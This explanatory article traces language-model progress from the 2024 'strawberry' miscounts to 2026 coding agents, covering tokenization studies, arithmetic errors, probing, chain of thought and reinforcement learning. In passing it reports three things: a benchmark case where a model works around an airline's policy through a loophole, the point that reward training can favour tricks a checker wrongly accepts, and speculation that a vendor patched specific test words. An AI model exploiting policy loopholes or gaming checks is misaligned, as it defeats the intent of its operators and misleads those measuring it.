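# From Miscounted Letters to Working Agents: How Much Language Models Change in Eighteen Months

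## The eighteen-month comparison and what it claims

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and such models run chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. In August 2024 people were sharing screenshots of these chatbots miscounting the r's in "strawberry", usually answering two instead of three. In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, wrote that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied to his blog. A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project largely by itself, opening files, changing them and running the result. Writers on AI often compare the screenshots with Karpathy's post, written eighteen months later, to show how fast the technology is moving.

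### From the screenshots to o1

A language model receives the text so far as a row of tokens (chunks of text, often parts of words) and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the row and runs the model again until the answer is complete. *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) gives the tokens for "strawberry" as "st", "raw" and "berry", so the model never receives ten separate letters. The usual explanation of the miscount starts with this split, though Yank-Jacobs doubts that it is enough.

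People were already asking the question by 10 August 2024, when the blogger legoktm (2024) pointed out in *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* that ChatGPT had a little-known way of getting it right. It could write a short program in Python to count the letters, run it in a closed-off environment and use the result in its answer. This is a tool call, a model's request for outside software to run something and return the result. But the user had to tell ChatGPT to use Python, and so had to know beforehand that it would otherwise fail.

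By the end of the month, the joke had reached the press. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024) collected several examples. The novelist John Scalzi complained that a chatbot, after being argued into the right number, would give the wrong one when he asked again in the same conversation. A journalist for *Inc.* spelled the word out for ChatGPT, which complimented the journalist on a clever trick but still answered two. One reader reported that it got "raspberry" and "loganberry" right. According to Yank-Jacobs, most models of that generation got letter counts wrong about half the time.

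On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which OpenAI (2024) described as the first of a series of models that would "spend more time thinking before they respond". The model uses the extra time to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers, and each step becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. A model trained to write a long chain of thought first is called a reasoning model. OpenAI reported that its ordinary chat model, GPT-4o, solved 13% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the reasoning model solved 83%. On the day of release, Willison (2024) warned in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that the new models brought major trade-offs in cost and performance and were not simply the next step up from GPT-4o.

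The project was rumoured to be codenamed Strawberry, and TechSpot reported that OpenAI marked the launch by posting an example of o1 answering the strawberry question. Willison quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company picked the codename at random and that it had nothing to do with the joke.

The models that people were laughing at stayed in use after o1-preview was released. At launch, paying subscribers could send o1-preview only 30 messages a week. It could not browse the web, and the version for software developers could not make tool calls. OpenAI expected GPT-4o to be more capable for many common uses in the near term. Two weeks after the launch, a reader of Language Log was still getting the answer "two r's" from Gemini.

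### From o1 to working agents

Other companies soon released reasoning models too. Anthropic released its first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 24 February 2025, along with Claude Code, a program that runs Claude as an agent on a programmer's own files. At that point Willison (2025), in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, could name only two big model families without a reasoning model, Mistral's and Meta's.

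In an agent, software called the harness runs the model in a loop and supplies its tools and memory. The model makes a tool call, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model decides what to do next. To fix a bug, it might search the code, edit a file, run the tests, read the error message and edit again. An agent can get better because the model or the harness improved, and an outside observer sees only the combined result. In *Eight more months of agents*, the programmer Crawshaw, who was building his own agent when Claude Code came out, credits the models with nearly all of the following year's progress and says harnesses had hardly improved.

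Agents had a poor reputation for most of 2025. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that in October Karpathy called them slop and said it would take another decade to make them work. On 24 November Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. In *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the company called it the best model in the world for coding and agents, and reported that it had outscored every human candidate on a two-hour exam for applicants to one of Anthropic's engineering jobs.

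Much of the other evidence in such announcements comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. The scoring rule matters as much as the tasks. Anthropic gives an example from the agent benchmark τ2-bench. The model plays an airline's service agent, and a customer wants to change the flights on a basic economy ticket, which the airline does not allow. Opus 4.5 found that the airline's policy let any passenger change cabin, so it proposed to upgrade the customer first and then change the flights. The benchmark counted this as a failure because its scoring rule treats refusal as the right response.

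Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that scores get so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates models. On MATH Level 5, a set of competition mathematics problems, the *o1-preview* page from the research group Epoch AI lists 51% for GPT-4o, 82% for o1-preview and 98% for the best model to date. A better model could score only about two percentage points higher.

In December 2025 many programmers, including Karpathy, tried Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and announced that agents had become good. "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer," he wrote. In January, according to The Decoder, he said that agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" the month before. He prefaced his February statement about December with the caveat that "there are a number of asterisks".

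### Where the clock starts

Karpathy's own comparison covers two months. He said explicitly that programming had not changed gradually, and dated the change to "specifically this last December". The comparison spans eighteen months only if someone starts it from the strawberry screenshots.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses an even earlier starting point. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay dated 26 January 2026, he wrote that three years before, AI "struggled with elementary school arithmetic problems" and could barely write a line of code. He wrote that models were now beginning to make progress on unsolved problems in mathematics, and that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. Amodei's company sells the kind of model he describes, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how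 AI 'will test' humanity*, called the essay as much a marketing message as a prophecy, but added that this did not make it insincere.

The strawberry screenshots fall a little past the middle of Amodei's timeline. A reader who follows the models from early 2023 sees three years of improvement, with an odd spelling problem along the way. Starting in August 2024 makes the same models seem to go from a child's mistake to professional work in half that time.

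The two men also describe the pace of change differently, with Amodei writing of a "smooth, unyielding increase" in ability behind the swings of public opinion and Karpathy of a sudden break. Both can be right. Wiblin's explanation of December is that models had become steadily less likely to make a mistake on any single step of a long job, until handing the job over was faster than doing it. If a job takes 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent of one another, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes about 13% of such jobs (0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times). A model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes about 61%. An improvement of one and a half percentage points per step looks small on a test of single steps, but it can determine whether the whole job is worth delegating.

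Other endpoints are just as defensible. Claude Code was available six months after the screenshots, so the interval is half a year if it ends with the first release of a well-known coding agent. If it ends when ChatGPT could first count the r's with Python, there is no interval, since ChatGPT could do that before the joke reached the press. If it ends when ChatGPT can count letters without such help, it had not ended by June 2026, when Yank-Jacobs asked ChatGPT to count the n's in the days of the week and it failed.

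### Three claims in one

People who draw the comparison can mean any of three things by it, and often mean all of them:

1. Models had a particular weakness, and it is gone.
2. Models have become more capable in general.
3. Progress will continue at the same rate.

Each could be true while the others are false, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

Showing that a weakness is gone requires testing more than its best-known example. On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official account on X announced that the chatbot could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry". Users then tried "cranberry", which also has three, and one of them got the answer one. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass...* (2026) reports an answer of two in the editor's own test and suggests that OpenAI may have fixed specific words without fixing the underlying difficulty. A proper test would use many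 words, including ones that no developer had reason to prepare for, and would ask each question several times, because a model's answer can change from one run to the next. It would also state the conditions, because a model that answers at once, the same model with a chain of thought, and the same model with Python are different systems for this purpose. The one with Python could already pass in August 2024.

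Measuring a change in general capability requires many kinds of task, with the same tasks used at both dates. The strawberry comparison sets a spelling question against a software project, so it mixes a change in the models with a change in what people asked them to do. Epoch AI tries to avoid this with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from 40 benchmarks into one number. GPT-4o scores 128 on it, o1-preview 134 and the best model listed 173. A combined score can rise while a single ability stays the same, so a chatbot that still miscounts the letters in "cranberry" does not refute general progress, just as perfect spelling would not establish it.

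Many popular versions of the claim rely on narrower evidence. In *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026), an essay that drew tens of millions of views, the head of an AI start-up says he describes an app in plain English, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to finished work. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, objected in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views* that Shumer gave no data and dealt poorly with the question of reliability. An account like Shumer's is evidence about one person's work with one kind of task. Finding out whether law or accounting has changed as much would require evidence from the tasks lawyers and accountants do.

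The claim about the future is the boldest of the three. Shumer writes that "the trajectory only goes one direction" and adds that if AI "even kind of works" at something today, it will almost certainly do it near perfectly in six months. Evidence that models will keep improving is not evidence that they will improve that quickly, since they could continue at a tenth of the present pace. Amodei is more guarded. He writes that if the exponential continues, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. He grants that this "is not certain", though he thinks a decade's record supports it.

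Forecasting the speed of progress requires enough repeated measurements on a single scale, such as the length of the tasks that models can complete, to show whether the pace has been steady. It also requires some reason to expect that whatever drove past gains, such as growing computing power, will keep growing. Even then, a prediction that progress will continue at "the same rate" depends on which past period the forecaster uses. Wiblin reports that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index ran at a roughly constant pace from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times as fast after reasoning models arrived in September 2024.

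## Controlled tests of letter counting and small arithmetic

Researchers have tested models' letter counting on thousands of words, changing one condition at a time, to find out how often they fail and why, which a screenshot of a single mistake can't show. Most of these experiments date from late 2024 and 2025 and use GPT-4o and other models of its generation. The 2026 experiments mainly use small open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine internally. Researchers have run similar experiments on arithmetic, partly because a sum, like a word, can reach the model in pieces that it has to combine.

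### What GPT-4o receives

Before GPT-4o processes a word, a program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens. According to *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2025), the tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. Most are sequences of letters that occur often in text. Longer tokens save computation because the model makes one prediction per token.

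*Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", the same split that Yank-Jacobs reports. The software replaces each token with an identification number, so the model does not receive even these short strings of letters. The model then looks up a long list of numbers that it learned for that token during training. The identification number for "berry" does not indicate that the token contains two r's.

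Getting from there to the right answer takes two steps:

1. Spelling: "st" contains no r, "raw" contains one and "berry" contains two.
2. Adding: 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.

A failure at either step can produce the famous wrong answer. A model that treats "berry" as having a single r can add correctly and still get two. A model that has the right letters for each token can also get two if it counts the tokens containing an r instead of the r's. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model may also lean towards small numbers because most letters occur in a word once or not at all. We can't tell from the screenshots which of these happened.

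People also make mistakes when they break words into letters. Conde and colleagues split "strawberry" into "str", "raw" and "berry", with one, one and two r's, but those pieces spell "strrawberry", which has four r's instead of three.

A model can learn some spelling without receiving letters as input. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which researchers recovered much of a token's spelling from the list of numbers the model uses to represent it. One explanation is that the tokenizer splits related strings in different places, so the training text contains many clues about which letters a token shares with other tokens.

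### Changing the tokens

If tokens cause the error, giving the model one letter per token should help. Zhang, Cao and You (2024) tested this on commercial models in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*. They could not replace the tokenizer, so they changed the format of the input. They generated random strings of a's and b's and asked GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, how many a's each string contained. The tokenizer merges the letters of a plain string into chunks of two to four, but adding quotation marks and commas around the letters makes each one a separate token.

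The experiment used 1,000 strings in each of three length ranges, with tools switched off. The model either answered immediately or first wrote out a running count. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the letter a.

| How GPT-4o mini received the string | 10–20 letters, answer at once | 10–20 letters, running count | 30–40 letters, answer at once | 30–40 letters, running count |
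|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, in chunks | 30.1 | 45.7 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| One token per letter | 50.7 | 96.8 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

With a running count, separating the letters raised the model's accuracy from under half to nearly 100% on short strings, and from almost zero to 56% on long ones. The wrong answers fit the same explanation, because when the model received the long strings in chunks, every error was an undercount, as would happen if it missed letters in some chunks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better overall, but separating the letters also raised its score on long strings, from 50.6% to 87.3%.

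Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, came to the opposite conclusion, that tokenization does not explain the failure. They asked nine models four kinds of question about 500 English words, including how often a given letter occurs. With the open-weight models they could control the tokenization directly, so they fed in the word one letter at a time and left the rest of the question unchanged. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell. Putting dashes, spaces or commas between the letters did not generally help either.

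Xu and Ma's results conflict with Zhang and colleagues' less than their conclusions do. In the table, separating the letters helps most when the model keeps a running count, which Xu and Ma did not ask for in their tokenization test. If a model has trouble adding, separating the letters will not correct an answer that it gives immediately.

That does not explain everything, because GPT-4o mini gained 20 points on short strings even when it answered immediately. How common the text is probably matters too. A chunk such as "abaa" is rare in ordinary text, so a model has had little chance to learn its spelling. "Berry" is far more common, so separating its letters may add little to what the model has already learned.

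Xu and Ma also tested two other popular explanations. One is that models have seen too little text spelled out in letters. To check it, they spelled out film reviews and tweets letter by letter and asked whether the writer was pleased or angry. The models did only slightly worse than with normal text. But recognising a word from its letters is a different skill from counting them. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) uses question-answering tests on which models stay competitive when their input arrives as single characters. As its title suggests, the models probably reassemble the words internally, which can let them do well on such tests without counting letters.

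Xu and Ma found no pattern to support the other explanation, that too many different letters in one word overwhelm the model. GPT-4o and Llama 3 did become less accurate as words grew beyond about ten letters.

They compare the counting scores with scores on two well-known benchmarks. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and GSM8K contains school-level math word problems.

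| Model | Counting a letter (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| InternLM 2 | 60.8 | 59.2 | 67.9 |
| Phi 3 | 39.0 | 75.7 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3 | 34.6 | 64.2 | 78.9 |
| DeepSeek V2 | 27.2 | 53.0 | 70.6 |

Percentages from different tests are not directly comparable, partly because guessing on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, but the ranking is still informative. Phi 3 comes second of these five on both benchmarks, but InternLM 2, which scores well below it on both, counts letters much better. Extra training on mathematics or code did not noticeably help models count either, although the code models solved the task perfectly when Xu and Ma asked them to write a Python program.

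### Which words go wrong

Fu and colleagues kept the tokenizer unchanged and looked for patterns in the errors. They drew 10,000 words at random from a list of a third of a million and asked eight models to count every letter in each word. A word counted as wrong if any of its letter counts was wrong. The prompt's one worked example, "strawberry", gave the correct count of three r's but left out the t. GPT-4o did best, with 17% of the words wrong, and most of the models got more than half wrong.

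A word's frequency made almost no difference to errors. The number of tokens correlated weakly with errors, at 0.14 to 0.30 depending on the model (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Repeated letters mattered more. Fu and colleagues measured repetition by subtracting the number of distinct letters in a word from its total number of letters, which gives 10 − 8 = 2 for "strawberry". This difference correlated with errors at 0.45 to 0.72.

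They also looked at letters that occur exactly twice in a word. Models made about as many errors when both copies were in one token as when they were in two. Models also seldom reported letters that a word did not contain. Fu and colleagues inferred that models can recognise letters but fail to count them, and that tokenization is not the main problem.

The comparison of double letters is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can recognise that "berry" contains an r without recognising that it contains two. An error on a double letter inside one token could therefore be a spelling failure, while an error on two letters in separate tokens could be an adding failure. Similar error rates do not show that these errors have the same cause, and Fu and colleagues list the possibility that models miss double letters within a token.

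Uzan and Pinter repeated this kind of analysis on a much larger scale, with 175,000 strings of four to ten characters, seven models and four tasks. The models had to answer with only a number. When counting a given letter, they were right 77% of the time on average, and GPT-4o was right 89% of the time. The number of tokens again had almost no correlation with correct answers (−0.05 on average). The true count had a stronger correlation (−0.31), with models making more mistakes when the letter occurred more often.

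Neither analysis can show that tokenization is harmless, because both include only tokenized words. They compare words split into few tokens with words split into many. Splitting a word into more tokens makes it easier to spell, because each token contains fewer letters, but it also gives the model more counts to add up. If these two effects roughly cancel out, the number of tokens will show little relation to errors even though tokenization causes some of them.

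*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by pairing English words with random strings of the same length. It tested eight open-weight models on several tasks, including counting the letters in a string. Tokenizers have fewer ready-made chunks for random letters, so a token held 1.9 letters on average in the random strings and 3.2 in the English words. If unfamiliar words were the difficulty, the random strings should have been harder. Of 197 comparisons across tasks and models, 25 showed a clear difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. The effect is real, but it was too small to detect in the other 172 comparisons.

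Larni and colleagues also report that, without a chain of thought, the models' accuracy on word length fell from 97.7% for English words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. This drop is more dramatic but less informative, since words with more tokens are usually longer. The errors are often small. Google's Gemma 4, for example, counted 11 letters in "undeclared" instead of 10, after receiving the word as the tokens "unde", "cl" and "ared".

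The effect of tokens is clearest when a question is about position. Uzan and Pinter asked models where in a word a letter first or last occurs. Average accuracy was 44% for the first occurrence and 32% for the last. GPT-4o's errors were most closely related to the length of the token that contained the letter, and it got the position wrong more often when that token was longer.

Reasoning models had trouble with letter positions as well. Language Log's *AI systems still can't count* (2025) describes a test from January of that year that asked chatbots to write a paragraph in which the second letters of the sentences spelled "CODE". DeepSeek's R1 used the first letters and claimed they were the second. OpenAI's o1 made the same mistake in one person's test and came close in another's. The much more expensive o1 pro got it right after four minutes and ten seconds. A reader then asked DeepSeek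 about "strawberry", and it listed the ten letters and correctly counted three r's.

So most of the findings are compatible. Models usually have some information about the letters in a token, which is why they rarely invent letters. Long tokens make the details harder to recover, especially the order of the letters. Counting repeated letters is a separate difficulty that remains even when the model receives the letters one by one. Researchers still disagree about how much each difficulty contributes when a model answers immediately about an ordinary word.

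*Understanding LLM Failures*, a 2026 paper on systematic errors, proposes tests that could settle this. The model would receive the same word split into tokens in different valid ways. Other tests would vary the word's length and number of repeated letters while keeping the number of tokens fixed. The model would also receive a correct spelling, then a corrupted one, to measure how much its final count depends on the spelling.

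### A right count inside a wrong answer

The process can also fail in a third place. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked inside small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models while they counted letters. A model passes its lists of numbers through a stack of layers that each change them, and the last layer determines the next token. At each layer, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier for reading a particular fact from the numbers, in this case the correct count.

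The models themselves scored close to the 33% that guessing would give on 10,000 questions whose answers were one, two or three equally often. Qwen and Gemma answered "1" almost every time. Yet at most layers the probes found the correct count more than 80% of the time, on words the probes had not been trained on. They often found it even when the model then gave the wrong answer.

Datta and colleagues tracked the answer from layer to layer and found that the last layers made the correct count less likely and the model's habitual answer more likely. In one Qwen model, the final layer raised the probability of "1" by about 30%. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) behaved like models with 2 or 3 billion. These results support Fu and colleagues' suspicion that models lean towards small numbers.

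A successful probe shows that a classifier can extract the count from the model, but the model itself may be unable to use it. The probes also did worse at the point where the model has to produce its answer, so some information had been lost by then. These were small models from 2024 that had to answer in a single step, and larger models may fail for other reasons.

Conde and colleagues showed that a little extra training can remove most of these errors. They asked GPT-4o to count the r's in 7,790 English words, and it got 1,188 of them wrong, or 15.25%. Then they fine-tuned it, continuing its training on a small set of other words paired with the correct number of r's. The fine-tuned version made 57 errors on the original words, or 0.74%.

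They also tried fine-tuning on the letters a and m. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| Version of GPT-4o | Counting r | Counting a | Counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.25 | 12.98 | 11.77 |
| Fine-tuned on r | 0.74 | 12.61 | 1.60 |
| Fine-tuned on a | 8.42 | 0.44 | 4.85 |
| Fine-tuned on m | 5.28 | 13.00 | 0.55 |

The tokenizer was the same before and after the model practiced counting r's, so tokens do not make letter counting impossible. Conde and colleagues think the model learned how many r's each token contains. That explanation is incomplete, because practice on r also removed most of the errors on m, which suggests that the model learned something about counting in general. The practice barely helped with a, and nobody has explained why. Zhang and colleagues had found that common letters such as a and e are harder to count than b and z, which may be related.

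When Xu and Ma fine-tuned Llama 3 on letter counting, its score rose from 34.6% to 70.4%, but its score on counting the distinct letters in a word fell from 57.8% to 35.0%. A developer can therefore fix a model's errors on a well-known question without improving related skills. TechRadar raised this possibility about ChatGPT's trouble with "cranberry".

### Why carrying is hard from left to right

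Arithmetic errors have a longer history. When Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, they showed it a few worked examples and then tested it on addition. It got every two-digit problem right, about 80% of three-digit problems, about a quarter of four-digit ones and fewer than a tenth of five-digit ones. Accuracy would not drop so steeply if the model were using a method that works for numbers of any length.

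In July 2024, shortly before the strawberry screenshots, people were sharing screenshots of chatbots saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. The question only requires comparing two decimals. A person could get it wrong by reading the digits after the point as whole numbers and comparing 11 with 9, or by treating the numbers as software versions, where 9.11 comes after 9.9. These screenshots don't show whether either confusion caused the chatbots' error.

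Longer sums are hard for a more definite reason, which a single carry is enough to show. Take 147 + 255. On paper, a person starts from the right:

- 7 + 5 = 12, so write 2 and carry 1.
- 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1.
- 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 402.

A model that answers at once has to write the 4 first. The hundreds digits add up to only 3, so the 4 depends on a carry from the tens. The tens digits add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the units do. The model therefore has to work out whether the units produce a carry before it writes the first digit.

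A carry can travel further in longer numbers. 33,333 + 66,666 is 99,999, but 33,333 + 66,667 is 100,000, so changing the last digit of one number changes every digit of the answer. A model has a fixed number of layers to trace the carries before it writes the first digit. If it writes out the columns from right to left, it can read each carry from its own text instead.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) argues that models that write one digit at a time use a shortcut when adding, looking only one column ahead to predict a carry. If the digits in that column add up to 8 or less, there is no carry, and if they add up to 10 or more, there is one. If they add up to exactly 9, the shortcut doesn't determine whether there is a carry, so the model has to guess.

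They tested the idea on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B with sums of two three-digit numbers. Only one of the 19 possible column sums is undecidable, so they predicted that the first digit would be right 97.4% of the time. It was right 94.6% of the time for Mistral and 97.1% for Gemma. Their calculation treats all 19 sums as equally likely, but the undecidable sum, 9, is the most common, since 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits produce it. Correcting for this lowers the prediction to about 95%, which fits Mistral better and Gemma slightly worse, though both results are still close to it.

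Better evidence comes from five sets of 100 sums that Baeumel and colleagues designed to separate the cases. Both models had trouble with the first digit in the two sets where the middle digits added up to 9, and did well in the other three. If the models use this shortcut, they should also do worse when adding more numbers. With four numbers, the carry can be anything from 0 to 3, and 9 of the 37 possible column sums are undecidable. Accuracy did fall steeply as the sums included more numbers.

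### How a network adds and multiplies

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a different mechanism in *The Shape of Addition*, based on the internal states of the model Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers. In their account, the model estimates a carry on a continuous scale and then rounds down, rather than handling it as a whole number.

The correct value of this estimate is the sum of the nearest column to the right divided by 10, plus the sum of the next column divided by 100, and so on. For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, which gives 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounded down, the carry is 1. The model's estimate contains some random error, but a small error doesn't change the carry here, because 1.45 and 1.57 also round down to 1.

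For 147 + 255 the value is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02. If the model estimated 0.98, it would round down to 0 and write 302. Wen and colleagues found that errors did cluster where the correct value was close to a whole number, and that wrong digits were usually off by one.

The two accounts agree that 147 + 255 is difficult but disagree about 147 + 245. In the second sum, the middle digits add up to 8, so looking one column ahead is enough. But the continuous estimate should be 0.92, close enough to 1 to make an error more likely than usual. The experiments used different models and numbers of different lengths, so each account may be right about its own case.

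When the model wrote a wrong digit, Wen and colleagues could often read the correct one from its internal state, as Datta and colleagues could with letter counts. Wen's group used this to detect and correct some errors while the model was running.

*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) summarises several studies which found that models represent numbers partly as repeating waves. These work roughly like a set of dials. A dial that goes round once every ten steps shows a number's last digit, and one that goes round every two steps shows whether the number is odd or even. Another part of the representation tracks the number's approximate size. To add two numbers, the network combines their positions on the dials.

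Bolton and colleagues then tested multiplication, which depends much more on carrying. Adding two numbers never produces a carry above 1, but multiplication can produce much larger ones. In 99 × 99, the units give 81, so the carry is 8. The tens then give 81 + 81 + 8 = 170, so the next carry is 17. The researchers tested five models with no more than about 3 billion parameters each. The models had to immediately answer 16,991 problems, ranging from one digit times one digit to three digits times four. Their overall accuracy ranged from 25% to 61% and fell as the number of carries rose. Gemma 4 E2B got 40% of the two-digit multiplications right but less than 1% of the largest problems.

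The rounding account did not fit these errors, and for one Qwen model it predicted them worse than a flat average would have. When that model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) 93% of the time, compared with 44% by chance. A model whose odd-even dial is more reliable than its ten-step dial would make errors like this. The pattern was much weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma.

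The same Qwen model's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. It got the approximate size right but not the exact digits, an error that is easy to overlook in a long calculation.

### What still goes wrong

Even models of modest size can now do some simple letter tasks almost perfectly. In Larni and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters gave the correct length for 70%, 88% and 96% of strings, respectively, after seeing four worked examples. Several models almost always correctly identified whether a string contained a given letter.

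Most models do much worse on tasks that require keeping track of changes or positions. In one task, the model has to work out how many single-letter edits turn one string into another. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B got 89% of these right, and no other model got more than 43%. In another, the model is given a text of 200 to 500 words and has to copy out the passage between two character positions, such as the 1,200th and the 1,230th. With four worked examples, the best model got 6.75% right, and no other model got more than 0.5%. A person would find this tedious and would probably need to mark the page, but a short computer program can do it instantly.

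These results do not extend directly to the leading commercial models, which Larni and colleagues left out. Uzan and Pinter included only commercial models with public tokenizers, and the newest was GPT-4o. Individual reports about ChatGPT in 2026, such as those about "cranberry" and the days of the week, show that errors still occur but not how often.

*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings*, a paper from October 2025, reports an arithmetic test of stronger models in which an answer counts as correct only if its first 15 significant digits are right. With its reasoning set to the minimum, GPT-5 got 77% of additions, 14% of multiplications and 7% of divisions right. At the maximum setting, it got 98% of multiplications right, but Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 42%. Even at its maximum, GPT-5 found the exact standard deviation of a set of numbers only 34% of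 the time.

Models still struggle to multiply long numbers. In April 2026, *Beyond Accuracy* reported that the strongest models it covered stayed above 50% on multiplication up to eight digits, while smaller models' performance dropped sharply at four. All of them failed at 15 digits. The difficulty grows quickly because the standard written method requires 64 single-digit products for two eight-digit numbers and 225 for two 15-digit numbers. The same models could still add large numbers, where the work grows only in proportion to the number of digits.

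This is a large improvement over GPT-3, which failed at most four-digit additions, although the tests differ too much to give a rate of improvement. Bolton and colleagues point out that commercial chatbots often pass larger calculations to a program, so users may never see the mistakes the model would make by itself.

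## What written reasoning and tools changed

To find out what has improved, we need to know whether an answer came from the network itself, the steps it wrote out or a program it called. The strawberry question is small enough to follow from start to finish.

### One question, three routes

A model makes one pass through its layers for each token it writes, and in most models the number of layers doesn't change with the difficulty of the question. In a 2026 article on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka describes a small open-weight model that goes through its 22 layers twice, which gives it 44 steps to compute the next token. Anything it can't compute in those steps has to come from text it has already written or from an outside program.

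If the model answers the strawberry question at once, a single pass has to do both the spelling and the adding.

The model can also spell the word out and number the r's as it goes: s, t, r (1), a, w, b, e, r (2), r (3), y. Once "r (2)" is in the text, the model only has to add one at the next r, so it doesn't have to count all the r's in a single pass through the network. The network still has to supply the spelling, but only one letter at a time.

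With a tool, the model writes a line of Python:

`"strawberry".count("r")`

Python stores the word as ten separate characters, compares each one with "r" and returns 3, so the model doesn't have to do the adding. It also doesn't need to know how to spell the word, because it can copy the tokens from the question. It still has to recognise that it should use code, put the right word and letter in the code, and report the result.

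In August 2024, legoktm found that GPT-4o could already use Python to count the letters if the user told it to. Typing the word with spaces between its letters also produced the right answer, though legoktm had previously had mixed results with that trick. Written steps can fail, however. In the viral post that legoktm was answering, the chatbot counted one r in "straw" and two in "berry", gave the total as three, and then insisted that "strawberry" had only two.

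Models already had tools by the time of the joke. Willison (2025), in *2025*, his review of that year, recalls using ChatGPT's Python feature in early 2023, more than a year earlier. Models later became better at using tools: choosing one without being told to, using several in a sensible order, and checking the results. Willison writes that he was slow to see the point of reasoning models because the early demonstrations involved solving logic puzzles and counting the r's in "strawberry", neither of which he needed. He came to think their real value was in "driving tools". For example, connecting a model to a search engine had given him questionable results in the past, but by the end of 2025 GPT-5 could often answer even his more complex research questions that way.

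### Training on answers that a program can check

Much of this skill comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a score and changes in the direction of whatever scored well. Language models first learn by predicting the next token of existing text, which gives them a great deal of knowledge but little practice at solving problems themselves. Developers then add a stage that uses verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose success a program can check quickly. It works roughly like this:

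1. The model receives a problem and writes several attempts, which differ because the software picks tokens partly at random.
2. A program scores each attempt, by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running tests on the code.
3. The training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.
4. The process repeats with many other problems.

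In a common version of the method, the software compares each attempt's score with the average score. If two of eight attempts are right and score 1 each, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts get a weight of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need a large supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time.

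A model can learn in training to write out its steps without being told to. If attempts that spell a word letter by letter are right more often than attempts that guess, training makes the model spell words out more often. Karpathy, quoted by Willison, says that models trained this way "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans", such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations and going back when something fails. But a lucky guess gets the same score as sound work, and so does a trick that the checker wrongly accepts.

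Tool use can be trained in the same way, because a tool call is also a string of tokens. Raschka describes how to teach a model to operate a computer. The harness sends the model a task and a screenshot, the model predicts a click or a key press, and the harness carries it out and sends back a new screenshot. This continues until the task succeeds or fails, and the outcome becomes the training signal. If calling a tool at a certain point tends to lead to success, the model becomes more likely to call it in similar situations.

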